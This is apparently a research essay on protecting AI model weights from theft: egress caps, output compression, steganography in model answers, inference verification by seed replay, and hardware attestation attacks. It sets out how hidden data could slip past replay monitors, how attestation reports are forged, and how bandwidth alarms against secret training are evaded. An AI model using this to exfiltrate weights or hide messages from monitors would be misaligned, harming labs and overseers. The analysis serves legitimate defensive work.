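A reasonable middle case is a 1 TB model at a lab that sends out 1 TB of text a day (about 375 billion words). If the cap is set at exactly that rate, stealing the weights would take a full day and use all the outbound capacity, cutting off every customer, so the lab would notice quickly. But if the cap is four times the average rate to leave room for the busiest hour, a thief could use the spare capacity to finish in eight hours without delaying anyone's answer.

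Greenblatt's 2024 case for upload limits assumed much larger models. He guessed that GPT-6 would take up about 100 TB and generate about 200 trillion tokens in six months. His traffic forecast looks about right. By the estimate above, OpenAI's interface was already sending out about 160 trillion tokens every six months in October 2025, though that covers all its models. But the Grok models are only a few per cent of the size he expected, so his size forecast looks far too high.

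### Sending the same answers in fewer bits

Text is predictable, so a lab can compress its answers before they cross the boundary and then lower the cap. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) measured how much smaller compression could make the answers. Two of the five authors, Nicholas Carlini and Keri Warr, work at Anthropic.

The basic method is arithmetic coding. A small language model predicts each next token, and the coder spends few bits on tokens the model expected and many on surprises. A token to which the model gave probability *p* costs

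$$-\log_2 p \ \text{bits}$$

so a token with a 50% chance costs one bit and a one-in-a-thousand token costs about ten. An identical small model outside the enclave makes the same predictions and recovers the exact text. Thieves can reach that outside copy more easily, so it has to be a model the lab can afford to lose, such as a public one.

Rinberg and colleagues used Mistral-7B, a public model, to compress real chatbot conversations to 0.18 of their original size. They then trained adapters, small add-ons that specialise a model, for ten topics such as code or role-play. The ratio fell to 0.09 with the right adapter, and to 0.10 when they chose the adapter from the user's question alone. The main engineering problem is that the two copies of the small model must produce exactly the same probabilities. A tiny rounding difference between machines can garble everything after it, and no one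 has a robust solution yet.

A lab can shrink its output further if the user doesn't need the exact wording. When Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote its solutions to competition maths problems as briefly as it could, the rewrites were about a quarter as long. Their denser text was harder to compress, but the overall ratio still fell to between 0.034 and 0.039, which the study rounds to 0.03. A maths solution can be shortened without losing the answer, but someone who asked for a patient explanation or a short story would lose much of what they wanted.

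The most extreme method works like Twenty Questions. A small model outside the enclave, Claude Haiku 4.5, attempts the problem and then asks ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt, such as whether a certain step is correct. Opus, running inside the enclave, answers each question with one bit, and Haiku revises its solution. A copy of Haiku inside the enclave can predict the outside copy's questions, so they don't have to cross the boundary. Ten bits replace an answer of up to 18,000 bits, which gives compression ratios of 0.0006 to 0.004.

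| Method | Size relative to the original | Time to remove 1 TB, starting from 1 TB of text a day |
|---|---|---|
| No compression | 1 | 1 day |
| Arithmetic coding with a base model | 0.18 | 5.6 days |
| The same with topic adapters | 0.09 | 11 days |
| Shortened answers | about 0.03 | 33 days |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 0.0006 to 0.004 | 250 days to 4.6 years, if it always worked |

It usually doesn't work. The next table covers only problems that Haiku got wrong and a stronger Claude model could solve, since those are the ones that justify using a stronger model. The last column comes from a control experiment in which Haiku answered its own questions.

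| Test | Still wrong after asking Opus | Still wrong after asking itself |
|---|---|---|
| School maths | 77% | 81% |
| Algebra | 73% | 71% |
| Geometry | 63% | 72% |
| Number theory (12 problems) | 28% | 33% |
| Graduate science (15 problems) | 60% | 60% |
| Competition maths (AIME) | 93% | 89% |
| Python programming | 62% | 64% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 92% | 94% |

The control weakens the result more than the failure rate does. It showed that most of the improvement came from Haiku checking its own work. Opus's ten bits added little except in geometry, even though Opus had seen the correct answers, which it wouldn't have in real use. In some failures, Haiku verified every step of a solution that had started from the wrong set-up. On programming problems, it asked about things like type hints when the bug was elsewhere. Asking 100 questions instead of ten barely helped.

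A lab could use yes-or-no answers where they work and shortened answers elsewhere, provided it could tell which was which. If the method worked for 30% of answers at a ratio of 0.001, the average would be

$$0.3 \times 0.001 + 0.7 \times 0.03 \approx 0.021$$

and the theft would take 47 days instead of 33. The answers that need more bits dominate the total, so the method would have to succeed about nine times in ten to stretch the theft to 250 days. For now, the compression a lab could count on is roughly tenfold.

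### Hiding weights in ordinary answers

A thief doesn't need spare capacity if the weights can be hidden in ordinary answers to customers, a technique called steganography. At most points in a sentence, several words would fit, and the server picks one at random. Someone who controls the server can make those picks follow a code instead. If "big" stands for 0 and "large" for 1, each choice between them carries one bit, and an accomplice with an ordinary account can read the bits from the answers. The answers still make sense, so customers have no reason to complain.

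Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimated how long such a theft would take. Their formula extends the basic one:

$$T = \frac{M \times c}{E \times N \times s}$$

*M* is the size of the model and *c* is the fraction that remains after the thief compresses it. *E* is the data sent to each user per day, *N* is the number of accounts the thief controls, and *s* is the share of each answer that can hold hidden data. They assumed a model like GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion parameters filling 3.6 TB, and 200,000 accounts, or 0.2% of an assumed 100 million daily users. They set *s* at a tenth, based on reports that text can hide up to five bits per word. Putting their figures into the formula gives these times:

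| What each account receives per day | Full weights | Weights compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

A longer theft also gives the lab more chances to detect it. If the lab has a 0.1% chance of noticing on any given day, a thief who needs 6,000 days has about a 0.25% chance of finishing, while one who needs 188 days has an 83% chance. The constant 0.1% is a simplification, since a more active thief should be easier to spot.

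Judging by the table, media matter more than text. A lab that sends speech, pictures or video straight from the machines holding its best model can hardly use a cap. Brown and colleagues suggest physically separating those machines from the ones that produce the final output. The language model would send only text, and a less valuable model elsewhere would turn it into speech or images. This doesn't work for a single model that generates video directly.

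### Replaying a sample of the answers

Hiding a message in a model's output depends on the server being free to choose between plausible words, and a lab can remove most of that freedom. The "random" choices in a language model come from a formula that starts from a number called a seed, so the same question, model and seed should produce the same words again. If the seed should have produced "big" and the server sent "large", the mismatch would need an explanation.

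*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses this in a detection method called inference verification. The gateway to the outside logs every question, answer and seed. A separate verification server takes a random sample of the log and runs the model again with the same seeds. Because the server already has the finished answers, it can check every position in one pass, which is typically three to ten times faster than generating them.

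The replay never matches perfectly. Computers round off long sums, and the rounding depends on the order in which the chips add the numbers, which changes with the load on the server. Usually this makes no difference, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one is chosen. About 2% of tokens in the experiments were at such near-ties.

The verification server therefore scores each token by how likely the model is to have produced it with that seed, allowing for rounding errors. Tokens that score above a threshold pass. For the rest, the server checks how highly the model ranked each one among the possible next tokens. A token near the top counts as suspicious, and one further down as dangerous.

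The scores lead to a limit on hidden data that holds however clever the thief's code is. If only one token would pass at some position, the thief has no choice there and can send nothing. If two would pass, the thief can send one bit, and if *A* would pass, at most

$$\log_2 A \ \text{bits}$$

Adding this up over all positions gives the most that anyone could hide without the server flagging it.

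Rinberg and colleagues tested four public models, with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, on 500 questions from real chatbot users. With the largest, Qwen3-30B, a thief could use less than 0.5% of each token's capacity of about 17 bits to carry stolen data, or less than a tenth of a bit per token. Stealing a 1 TB model through 1 TB of traffic a day would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. At 10 TB of traffic a day, it would take about 20 days.

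The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate below 10⁻² (1%) for this result, but the body gives 10⁻² per cent (0.01%). The smaller figure is probably right, because the graphs show the rate in per cent. If errors were independent, a 500-token answer would have a 99% chance of at least one false alarm at a 1% rate and a 5% chance at 0.01%. Even at 0.01%, a lab sending 500 billion tokens a day would get 50 million false alarms if it checked them all, so it has to look for patterns across users and machines instead of investigating single tokens.

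Sampling keeps the amount of replaying manageable. If 1% of answers carry hidden data that the scores can detect, replaying 460 answers gives a 99% chance of including at least one of them, and replaying 12,460 gives a 99% chance of including at least 100.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions about the rest of the system:

- The verification server runs its code correctly, and the thief hasn't compromised it as well.
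- The log records every message that leaves, exactly as it left, and nobody can alter it afterwards.
- The thief can't predict or influence which answers the server will replay.
- The verification server, which needs its own copy of the weights, isn't an exit for them.
- The seeds come from a trusted source, and the thief can't choose them or keep retrying until a useful one appears.
- Every answer corresponds to a real question, and no data leaves by other means, such as the timing of messages.

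The paper's description of the attacker allows outside users to set the seeds, but its list of assumptions rules this out. The guarantee would be much weaker if users could set them, so a lab should probably not let customers choose seeds.

The 0.5% figure also comes from ordinary questions. A thief would write questions that produce as many near-ties as possible, and Rinberg and colleagues leave open how much that would help. A commercial service may also be noisier than their test machines. When they sent OpenAI's 4o-mini the same question and seed 1,000 times, the answers branched at about 5% of points, compared with 0.2% for a Llama model on their own hardware. Many services speed up their models by having a smaller one draft the text. The experiments didn't cover this, and it could leave more room for hidden data. The method is promising and needs much less computation than replaying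 everything, but 200 days is an estimate for small models under good conditions.

### Why the two gains don't multiply

Compression and inference verification limit different thieves, so their elevenfold and 200-fold gains cannot be multiplied to conclude that a one-day theft would take six years.

If the verification server lets through 0.085 bits per token, a careful thief can hide 85 bits in a 1,000-token answer. Arithmetic coding shrinks the answer from about 2,000 bytes to 180, but once the text is unpacked, the accomplice outside still receives all 1,000 tokens and the 85 bits hidden in them. So the careful thief needs 200 days with or without compression.

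Compression slows down a reckless thief, who ignores the verification server and fills the cable with raw weights. At a ratio of 0.09, the cable carries 90 GB a day, so the theft takes 11 days instead of one. Replay would expose this tampering almost at once, but that only helps if somebody acts on the alarm, and without compression the weights might be gone before anyone did. With both compression and replay in place, the thief can choose between 11 days with a high risk of discovery and 200 days with a low one.

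Shortening the answers slows down both thieves because fewer tokens leave. If answers were a quarter as long, a careful thief could hide about 21 bits in each instead of 85, and the theft would take about 800 days. Nobody has tested this combination. Shorter text is less predictable and might have more near-ties per token, which would reduce the slowdown.

### A model that only the lab uses

The numbers look much better for a model without customers, such as the unreleased Anthropic model that Axios reported on. A lab has far fewer staff than users, and the staff can work on site, where the model runs, if they have to.

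By one informal estimate, about 20 AI safety researchers and their AI agents together receive about 0.7 GB a day from the models they use, or 35 MB per researcher. A lab with 2,000 such researchers would need about 70 GB a day. With a cap at that level, stealing a 5 TB model would take 71 days, compared with five days at 1 TB a day.

Most of those 35 MB probably go to agents and programs, since nobody could read them all. A person reading for eight hours at 250 words a minute would get through 120,000 words, or about 0.7 MB. If only text that people read had to cross the boundary, 2,000 staff would need 1.4 GB a day. At that rate, stealing a 5 TB model would take more than nine years. Compression could lower the cap by about another factor of ten.

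How close a lab could get to that depends on where its agents work. The draft SL5 standard places experiments run by AI models outside the weight enclave, so their instructions and code would use some of the cap. Moving more of this work inside would save bandwidth but put more software next to the weights.

The advantage may also be temporary. If the lab later releases the model to the public, it has to raise the cap or open new exits, and the weights become roughly as exposed as those of any other public model. The lab could instead release a smaller model and keep the large one behind the low cap. Rinberg and colleagues sketch a layered arrangement like this, but point out that it would add little protection if theft of the smaller model were just as dangerous.

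### Smaller things to steal

Labs already compress model weights to a half or a quarter of their original size so that the models run faster, and they stop where quality starts to suffer. A thief can compress the weights further, because the stolen model doesn't need to run well straight away. The thief can repair some of the damage later by training the model a little more.

Brown and colleagues tried this on Qwen2-1.5B, a small public model that normally uses 16 bits per parameter. They replaced groups of weights with the nearest entries in a short list of typical patterns, then retrained the model on 1 billion tokens, about 0.01% of its original training data. At 1.15 bits per parameter, its score on a general-knowledge test fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. An existing compression method reduced the model's score to the level of random guessing.

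The paper describes this as 16-fold compression, although 16 bits divided by 1.15 is closer to 14. It also understates how much the model lost. Its error in predicting web text rose considerably, from 3.28 to 3.69 on a standard measure. A larger model, Qwen2-7B, fared worse, falling from 70.5% to 48.5% on the knowledge test at about 1.5 bits per parameter, though it received only a twentieth of the retraining. The claim that compression could reach 100-fold or more rests on Llama-3-70B, but the researchers measured only how closely its compressed weights matched the originals, not whether the compressed model could still answer questions.

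Even the modest version would help a thief get past a defender's cap sooner. If the 1 TB model in the round case stores each parameter in eight bits, compressing it to 1.15 bits per parameter leaves 144 GB. The careful thief would then need 29 days instead of 200.

A lab has few good ways to make its weights less compressible. Brown and colleagues trained a model to resist compression, but the compressed file was only 3 to 10% larger. They also examined regularly rotating the numbers inside a model's attention layers without changing its answers, which is similar to Greenblatt's idea of reshuffling the neurons. A thief could easily undo this for a single layer, but rebuilding a whole model was much harder. They had more success with a hidden watermark that records where and when a copy was made, which may help to trace a theft but doesn't slow it down. The watermark survived further training,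 though they didn't test it against a thief trying to remove it.

Some valuable models are small to begin with. After OpenAI released faster reasoning models, Greenblatt said his scheme looked somewhat less compelling. He guessed with very low confidence that one of them, o1-mini, had about 100 billion parameters. At eight bits per parameter, its weights would take up 100 GB, which a thief could send out in under two and a half hours at 1 TB a day.

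Adapters are smaller still, often 10 to 200 MB. If a company runs a public model with a private adapter, it has only the adapter to protect, and a thief limited to 0.7 GB a day could copy that out in 20 minutes to seven hours. Frontier labs could have the same problem if a thief already has last year's model and this year's differs from it only by an adapter. The lab would then have to use the adapter's size in the formula, however large the full model is.

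### Copying abilities from answers

The cap does not stop distillation, in which the copier trains another model on answers that the lab sends out willingly. According to rud.is's summary of Anthropic's August risk report, a successful attack needs roughly 10,000 transcripts and has to produce a real improvement in high-risk abilities such as hacking. At 20,000 tokens each, those transcripts would come to 400 MB, 1/2,500 the size of a 1 TB model, and any cap that let a lab serve its customers would let that much through.

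Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes three such campaigns and argues that the apparently rapid progress of some foreign labs depends in significant part on abilities extracted from American models. Anthropic competes with the labs it accuses and uses this claim to argue for chip export controls, so its view of how much they gained isn't neutral. The problem has continued, and Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) includes distillation among seven kinds of misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

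A distilled model is usually much weaker than the original, as Brown and colleagues note, so distillation isn't a full substitute for the weights. But it does make a cap less valuable. If a rival can get 70% of a model's value from its answers, even perfect protection of the weights preserves only the remaining 30%.

Defences against distillation change what the answers contain. According to rud.is, Anthropic gives users a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text, and has Claude Haiku 4.5 shorten the comments that a model writes between tool uses. When Anthropic tested these defences by training other models on the protected transcripts, the models improved clearly less at coding and hacking, while the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic describes the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them. They also reduce how much text leaves,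 so a lab using them could set its egress cap slightly lower.

### Measuring the ratio

Two measurements would largely settle whether a cap can protect a particular model. The first is the size of the smallest useful copy. A lab could measure this by having a skilled team compress and retrain its real frontier model, then recording the smallest file that still performed nearly as well. Experiments on models with a few billion parameters can't provide this figure. The second is the total amount of data, after compression, that has to leave all the sites holding the weights each day, including peaks.

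By current estimates, a cap would be far too loose to stop theft. The table combines the figures above, assuming that the cap equals average outbound traffic and that a thief uses the full capacity it allows.

| Case | Smallest useful copy | Data leaving per day | Time to steal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model, pessimistic | 430 GB | 630 GB | 16 hours |
| Public model, optimistic | 6 TB | 30 GB | 200 days |
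| Internal model, including agents' traffic | 430 GB | 6.3 GB | 68 days |
| Internal model, only what staff read | 430 GB | 0.13 GB | 9 years |

The 430 GB copy is a model with 3 trillion parameters stored at 1.15 bits each. The pessimistic case for public models assumes 7 TB of text a day, compressed to 9% of its original size. The optimistic case assumes 1 TB a day of shortened answers and a thief who can't compress the weights at all. The resulting estimates for public models differ by a factor of about 300, so a cap could hardly matter or could make theft take longer than most intrusions last. For internal models, the delay is at least two months even with the pessimistic copy size.

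A verifier could measure the traffic without reading it, by counting the bytes on each cable for a month. Measuring the smallest useful copy requires access to the weights, so that would have to happen inside the lab, perhaps with an independent team watching. A lab that regards both figures as trade secrets could publish only the ratio, for example that its smallest useful copy equals 40 days of traffic. It would have to repeat the measurement often, because those 40 days would shrink to five in six months if traffic doubled every two months, as Google's did in the summer of 2025.

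## Can an outsider trust hardware that the lab owns?

A verifier who counts the bytes on a lab's cables, or checks a chip's signature on the software it loaded, relies on equipment kept in the lab's building. This matters little if the lab is honest and the verifier is worried about hackers, but if the verifier suspects the lab or the government behind it, the suspect could tamper with the equipment.

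Chipmakers developed confidential computing for customers such as a hospital that rents a cloud server and doesn't want the cloud company's administrators to read its patients' records. They relied on the cloud company to prevent physical tampering, since it has guards, cameras and a reputation to lose. In a check on weight security, the verifier is in the hospital's position and the lab is in the cloud company's. The lab can spend a week tampering with a server in a private room while its own guards keep others out.

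Many labs rent their machines, so a dishonest lab might need a cloud company's help to tamper with them. That would reassure a domestic regulator, but a rival state would expect the lab's government to be able to compel both companies.

### Attacks through the memory slot

The main physical attacks published since 2025 go through a server's memory. The processor encrypts protected data before sending them to memory modules, which plug into slots on the motherboard. Researchers place a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a module and its slot, where it can monitor or interfere with the traffic.

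Two of these attacks appeared in the autumn of 2025 and work on DDR4, an older generation of server memory. WireTap, described in SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, extracted an attestation key from SGX, an Intel technology that protects individual programs. Battering RAM, from a team led by the Belgian university KU Leuven, works on both SGX and SEV-SNP, AMD's counterpart to Intel's TDX. Later that autumn, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended WireTap's approach to DDR5, the memory in current servers. In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) moved from reading DDR5 traffic to interfering with it.

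| Attack | Access needed | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Physical access to a DDR4 server | Under $1,000 | An attestation key for Intel SGX |
| Battering RAM | Limited physical access to a DDR4 server's motherboard | Under €50 | Protected data on Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | Physical access to a DDR5 server and control of its operating system | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines, and signing keys from inside a protected AMD machine |
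| DDRop | One brief visit to a DDR5 server and control of its software | $159 in parts | Control of protected memory on Intel TDX, and forged attestation reports |

Earlier researchers had estimated that such equipment cost about $170,000, which made the attacks seem feasible only for a well-funded laboratory. TEE.fail is also quick. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes a news report that it takes three minutes, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an online analysis, gives a figure of about 15 minutes.

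The attacks exploit trade-offs that chipmakers made to protect more memory. The old version of SGX for personal computers covered 512 megabytes and encrypted the same data differently each time. Server versions cover up to a terabyte but encrypt the same data at the same address identically each time. Someone watching the traffic can therefore recognise repeated values and use them to work out a secret. The server versions also don't check that memory holds the latest data. DDRop discards some of the processor's updates, and the processor then reads the old contents as if they were current.

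Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the attack does not change the company's earlier position that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the same and adds that AMD plans no mitigations. AMD gave a similar answer about the type of attack that Battering RAM uses. The team behind DDRop told both companies about the attack before publication.

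A fix for existing machines is unlikely. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption with an update, so the remedy is a new processor. Where an update can help, the companies have sometimes released fixes even for attacks they consider outside their threat models, as AMD did for another physical attack in December 2025.

The manufacturers' position is reasonable for the hospital. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that machines in closely guarded data centres resist these attacks better, because somebody has to install the interposer by hand. De Meulemeester and colleagues list dishonest technicians, tampering during delivery and government compulsion among the ways an attacker could still get physical access, but a lab that owns the server already has it.

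### One leaked key

Only the signature ties an attestation report to a real chip, so anyone who has the signing key can produce a valid report on an ordinary computer with no protected area. The verifier's fresh random number doesn't prevent this, because the forger can sign the number too.

Intel certifies a key that belongs to one processor, that key certifies a second key, and the second key signs the reports. Chuang and colleagues extracted the processor's key from a machine that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date. With it, they could certify their own signing keys and sign any SGX or TDX report they chose. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes a forged report that passed at Intel's highest trust level even though its software measurements were nonsense.

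One forged report could be enough to steal a model. If the forger puts its own public key in the report, the key service will encrypt the decryption key for the weights with it and send the result to the forger. In the records, the theft would look like a normal release to an approved server.

DDRop reaches the same result without extracting a key. The attacker starts a protected virtual machine containing a backdoor, then overwrites its stored measurement with that of an approved program. The processor then signs the false measurement. Intel offers a stricter memory-protection mode that stops some of the attack's other uses, but not this one.

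Chuang and colleagues recommend that customers accept reports only from a list of processors known to be in secure locations. This works well against a stranger who buys a server and attacks it at home, because its processor isn't on the list, but it does much less against a lab that has every listed processor in its own building.

Adding an NVIDIA report to the Intel one, as Asad and Grunseid describe, doesn't solve the problem either. Chuang and colleagues forged the Intel report, presented an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own, and passed the check while running AI workloads with no protection. Apple's requirement of two independent roots of trust would make forgery harder, but the verifier also has to know that both reports come from the same machine.

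An outsider can't easily establish that hardware owned by the lab is trustworthy, even when no key has leaked. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation report to an encrypted connection. None stopped a compromised server from passing off an uncompromised server's report as its own. The flaw affects Meta's system for processing WhatsApp messages, among others. A key service that encrypts only to a key generated inside the protected area may be less vulnerable than these connections, but the result is a reason not to assume so.

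### Attacks that need no visit

Some recent attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP need only software, so they also matter to a verifier who trusts the lab but fears hackers. Fabricked, published in 2026, interferes with how the processor routes memory traffic while it starts up. Tom's Hardware reports that it worked every time and let a malicious host read protected memory and forge attestation reports. *Mior* (2026) corrupts the same routing system in another way, with much the same result. *SKYFALL* recovers data from protected virtual machines through traces they leave in the processor's cache.

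*SKYFALL* and similar attacks mostly need only a patch. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack with more lasting effects, which extracts the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. An update might stop others from repeating the attack, but it can't protect a secret that has already been stolen.

An attacker needs deep control of the server to use any of these, and a lab's administrators have that control by default. A state hacking group that has spent months in the network might have it too.

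### What current AI chips lack

The draft SL5 standard calls for AI chips that can protect a model even if the rest of the server is hostile. Thiergart and colleagues want the weights to arrive encrypted so that only the AI chip can decrypt them. The chip would hold its own identity and keys, deny the server's main processor access to its memory, encrypt its traffic with other chips, and check that it runs only authorised code. It would also resist physical tampering wherever it holds unencrypted data.

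The draft names two ways NVIDIA's Blackwell chips fall short of this. They depend on a protected area in the CPU to isolate their memory and verify their code, so a compromised CPU can undermine the GPU's security even if the GPU has no flaws of its own. Commercial manufacturers also exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against.

Current chips also can't stop what Thiergart and colleagues call composition attacks, which combine operations that are each allowed. For example, one approved operation might copy part of the weights into a shared buffer, and another might send the contents of that buffer to the network. Both operations would pass a signature check.

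Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's Ascend AI chips, addresses several of these problems. It doesn't require the CPU to be trustworthy, and the AI chip controls access to its own memory. Its firmware attests to the sequence of tasks as well as to each task, which is necessary to defend against composition attacks. Not having to trust the CPU would probably make interposers much less useful, because an AI chip's main memory usually sits inside the same package, with no slot to open. The design wouldn't settle the matter between rival states, though, because American inspectors would be reluctant to trust a Huawei chip and Chinese inspectors would be reluctant to trust an NVIDIA one.

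New security features in chips take years, and a lab has to ask for them while the manufacturer is still designing the chip. A lab could avoid this wait by merging many small operations into a few large ones and verifying that the large ones can't leak data, alone or together. Thiergart and colleagues consider this promising but more complicated for the lab.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warned that existing AI chips might not be secure enough for checks between well-resourced states, even where the basic techniques were nearly ready. Scher and Thiergart saw the extraction of a chip's private key as the main danger for schemes in which chips report their own location. The recent memory attacks, which all came after the paper, support that judgement. They also thought physical inspection could often substitute for missing technology, and an outsider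 can see that work being done.

### Putting the verifier's device on the cable

A verifier can attach its own equipment to the lab's cables instead of relying on reports from the lab's chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* compares the two approaches. Features inside the chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but they face severe security problems, including suppliers that one side doesn't trust. Separate devices collect less information, but engineers can design them for security from the start and add some versions to chips that are already installed.

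An egress cap doesn't need a device that sees more, because the verifier only wants to know how much data left.

In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested a related limit in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*. They wanted to confirm that a data centre whose operator says it only answers requests isn't secretly training a large model, rather than to stop theft. Servers that train a model together constantly exchange gradients, whereas a server answering a question doesn't need to communicate with other copies of the model. For DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, they estimated that each group of GPUs would exchange roughly 260 GB per second in training, against about 1.4 MB per second when answering requests. A low limit on the links between groups should therefore cripple training but still let the servers answer requests.

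They rented two servers from Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two NVIDIA A100 GPUs. A 100-gigabit link connected the servers, and software on each one recorded the traffic every 15 seconds.

| Activity | Traffic between the two servers |
|---|---|
| Answering text requests | About 10 KB per second on average |
| Generating images | Bursts of up to about 700 KB per second |
| Ordinary training | 1 to 3 GB per second |
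| Low-communication training | Mostly none, with bursts of 150 to 200 MB per second |

A limit of 1 MB per second comfortably separates these activities, but it would have to rise with the size of the group. The 72 GPUs in the DeepSeek estimate would need about 11.5 megabits per second, slightly more than the suggested default of 1 to 10 megabits per second allows.

The last row of the table shows their attempt to evade the alarm. They used DiLoCo, a method in which each server trains alone for many steps and only occasionally combines its results with the others'. With 500 steps between exchanges, total traffic fell from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB. The alarm still went off because each exchange produced a burst of traffic far above the limit.

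A more patient evader would spread those exchanges out. At a steady 1 MB per second, ordinary training would have needed nearly four months to send its 10 TB, but DiLoCo could send its 100 GB in about 28 hours. Staying under a second alarm, which goes off at 2 GB in an hour, would stretch this to 50 hours. For a model of only 8 billion parameters, the limit seems more likely to delay evaders than to stop them. It should delay the training of a frontier model much more, since a single 1 TB exchange would take almost 12 days at 1 MB per second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin didn't test models of that size, and they warn that other training methods, such as reinforcement learning or training only an adapter, may also need far less traffic.

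A bandwidth limit that prevents hidden training won't necessarily prevent theft. At 1 MB per second, a thief can take a 1 TB model in those same 12 days. Loading a model onto the servers exceeds the limit, so the scheme needs an exception. The exception should apply only to incoming data, or a thief could use it to send the weights out.

### Two claims taken from the lab

The prototype's weakness is that the lab runs all of it. The verifier supplies the monitoring software, but the lab installs it on its own machines and sends back the results. The verifier must trust that the software covers every link between the servers and that nobody has altered the readings. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call this version "trivially spoofable" and say that an average developer could defeat it.

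They suggest supporting the claims with attestation from a TEE or a similar security chip. That would help against a careless lab, but the verifier would again depend on the kind of hardware that a determined lab could fool with a $159 interposer.

A separate device helps with the second claim, because the lab's administrators can't change readings that their machines don't produce. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, the British engineering firm Amodo has built a prototype that limits the bandwidth of each tray, a removable unit of servers in a rack. The prototype uses data processing units, which are network cards with their own processors. These cards raise the same doubts about suppliers and updates as any other rate limiter.

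In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo describes a more ambitious pilot on a rack of NVIDIA H200 GPUs. Network taps copy the traffic, and other machines repeat the model's calculations to check its outputs.

No device can establish the first claim by itself. A counter on one cable can't detect the cable next to it, so a person has to inspect the cabling.

### A device that both sides must trust

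Nuclear inspectors have struggled with the same problem for decades. Suppose an inspector wants to confirm that a container holds a real warhead. A radiation detector could confirm it, but the full reading would reveal how the host country builds its weapons. Both sides might accept a device that takes the reading and shows only a green or red light, but each would distrust a device built by the other. The inspector would fear that it always shows green, and the host would fear that it secretly stores the reading.

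Naci Cankaya's draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* concludes that rivals should stop trying to build a complex chip they can both trust. Arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer could hide a backdoor by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon, without adding any circuits, and that it would be very hard to find even with an electron microscope.

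An egress cap avoids most of this problem. The lab can encrypt everything before it reaches a limiter, so a verifier's device would reveal only how much data passes and when. Each side could also put its own limiter on the same cable, and the slower one would set the speed. The verifier would rely on its own limiter, and the lab wouldn't need to know what was inside it.

The lab would still have one good reason to object, because the verifier's limiter could cut off the lab's service in a crisis. The lab could keep a sealed bypass for emergencies and accept that the verifier would see the broken seal. The verifier, in turn, worries about leaving its limiter in the lab's building for months at a time.

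### Checking the contents without sharing a chip

Looking for weights hidden in ordinary answers is harder because a device has to read the lab's traffic. Cankaya's design lets two hostile states do this while each trusts only its own chips. The verifier places a tap on the cable, and the tap computes a hash of each stretch of traffic. The lab keeps the traffic, and only the hashes leave the building.

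The lab needs to know that the tap sends only hashes. A splitter, which is little more than two glass fibres fused together, gives the lab a copy of everything the tap sends. The lab computes the hashes from its own records and compares them with that copy. It also receives the tap's signal and retransmits it through its own equipment, to remove any message hidden in the timing or wavelength of the light. Another splitter lets the verifier confirm that the lab passed the hashes on correctly.

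The verifier then chooses some hashes at random and asks for the corresponding traffic. The lab brings the data into an isolated room inside its own building, where each side has a computer. Both computers check that the data match the hashes sent earlier, run the model again and compare the results. Nothing leaves the room until the two computers agree, and then usually only a short verdict. One-way optical links, called data diodes, carry the requests in and can't carry data out.

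This would fix two weaknesses in inference verification. The lab could no longer edit the log of what it sent, because the verifier would already have the hashes. The verifier also wouldn't have to trust a checking server owned by the lab. Both sides would still have to trust the splitters and diodes, but these contain no processor, and either side can take one apart.

A dishonest computer in the room could still leak one bit of information, a yes or a no, to its owner each time it deliberately disagreed with the other computer. Cankaya proposes agreeing in advance on a maximum number of such faults. A hundred a year would leak about 13 bytes, which is negligible compared with the size of the weights, though a spy might still learn something useful from well-chosen yes-or-no questions.

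Cankaya also argues that the system doesn't have to catch every violation, because a state that has signed an agreement wants to avoid exposure. If *p* is the chance of detection, *L* the cost of being caught and *G* the gain from cheating, cheating doesn't pay when

$$p \times L > G$$

Detection is better suited to violations that go on for months, such as secret training, than to theft. A state training in secret has to escape detection every time, while a thief may need to succeed only once and might accept being found out afterwards.

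The proposal is a working draft, and Cankaya describes its threat analysis as under-developed. The system is meant to use existing components and cost less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, as much as the hardware it monitors. The optical parts look practical. It is less clear that a real data centre can explain nearly all of its outgoing traffic, which includes administrators' sessions and file transfers as well as the model's answers.

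### Seals, random draws and wiring

Cankaya proposes several protections for the verifier's devices in addition to seals. Cameras or guards would record who enters the building and which equipment they touch. Sensors would monitor for unusual radio or sound signals, and inspectors would examine randomly selected parts on each visit.

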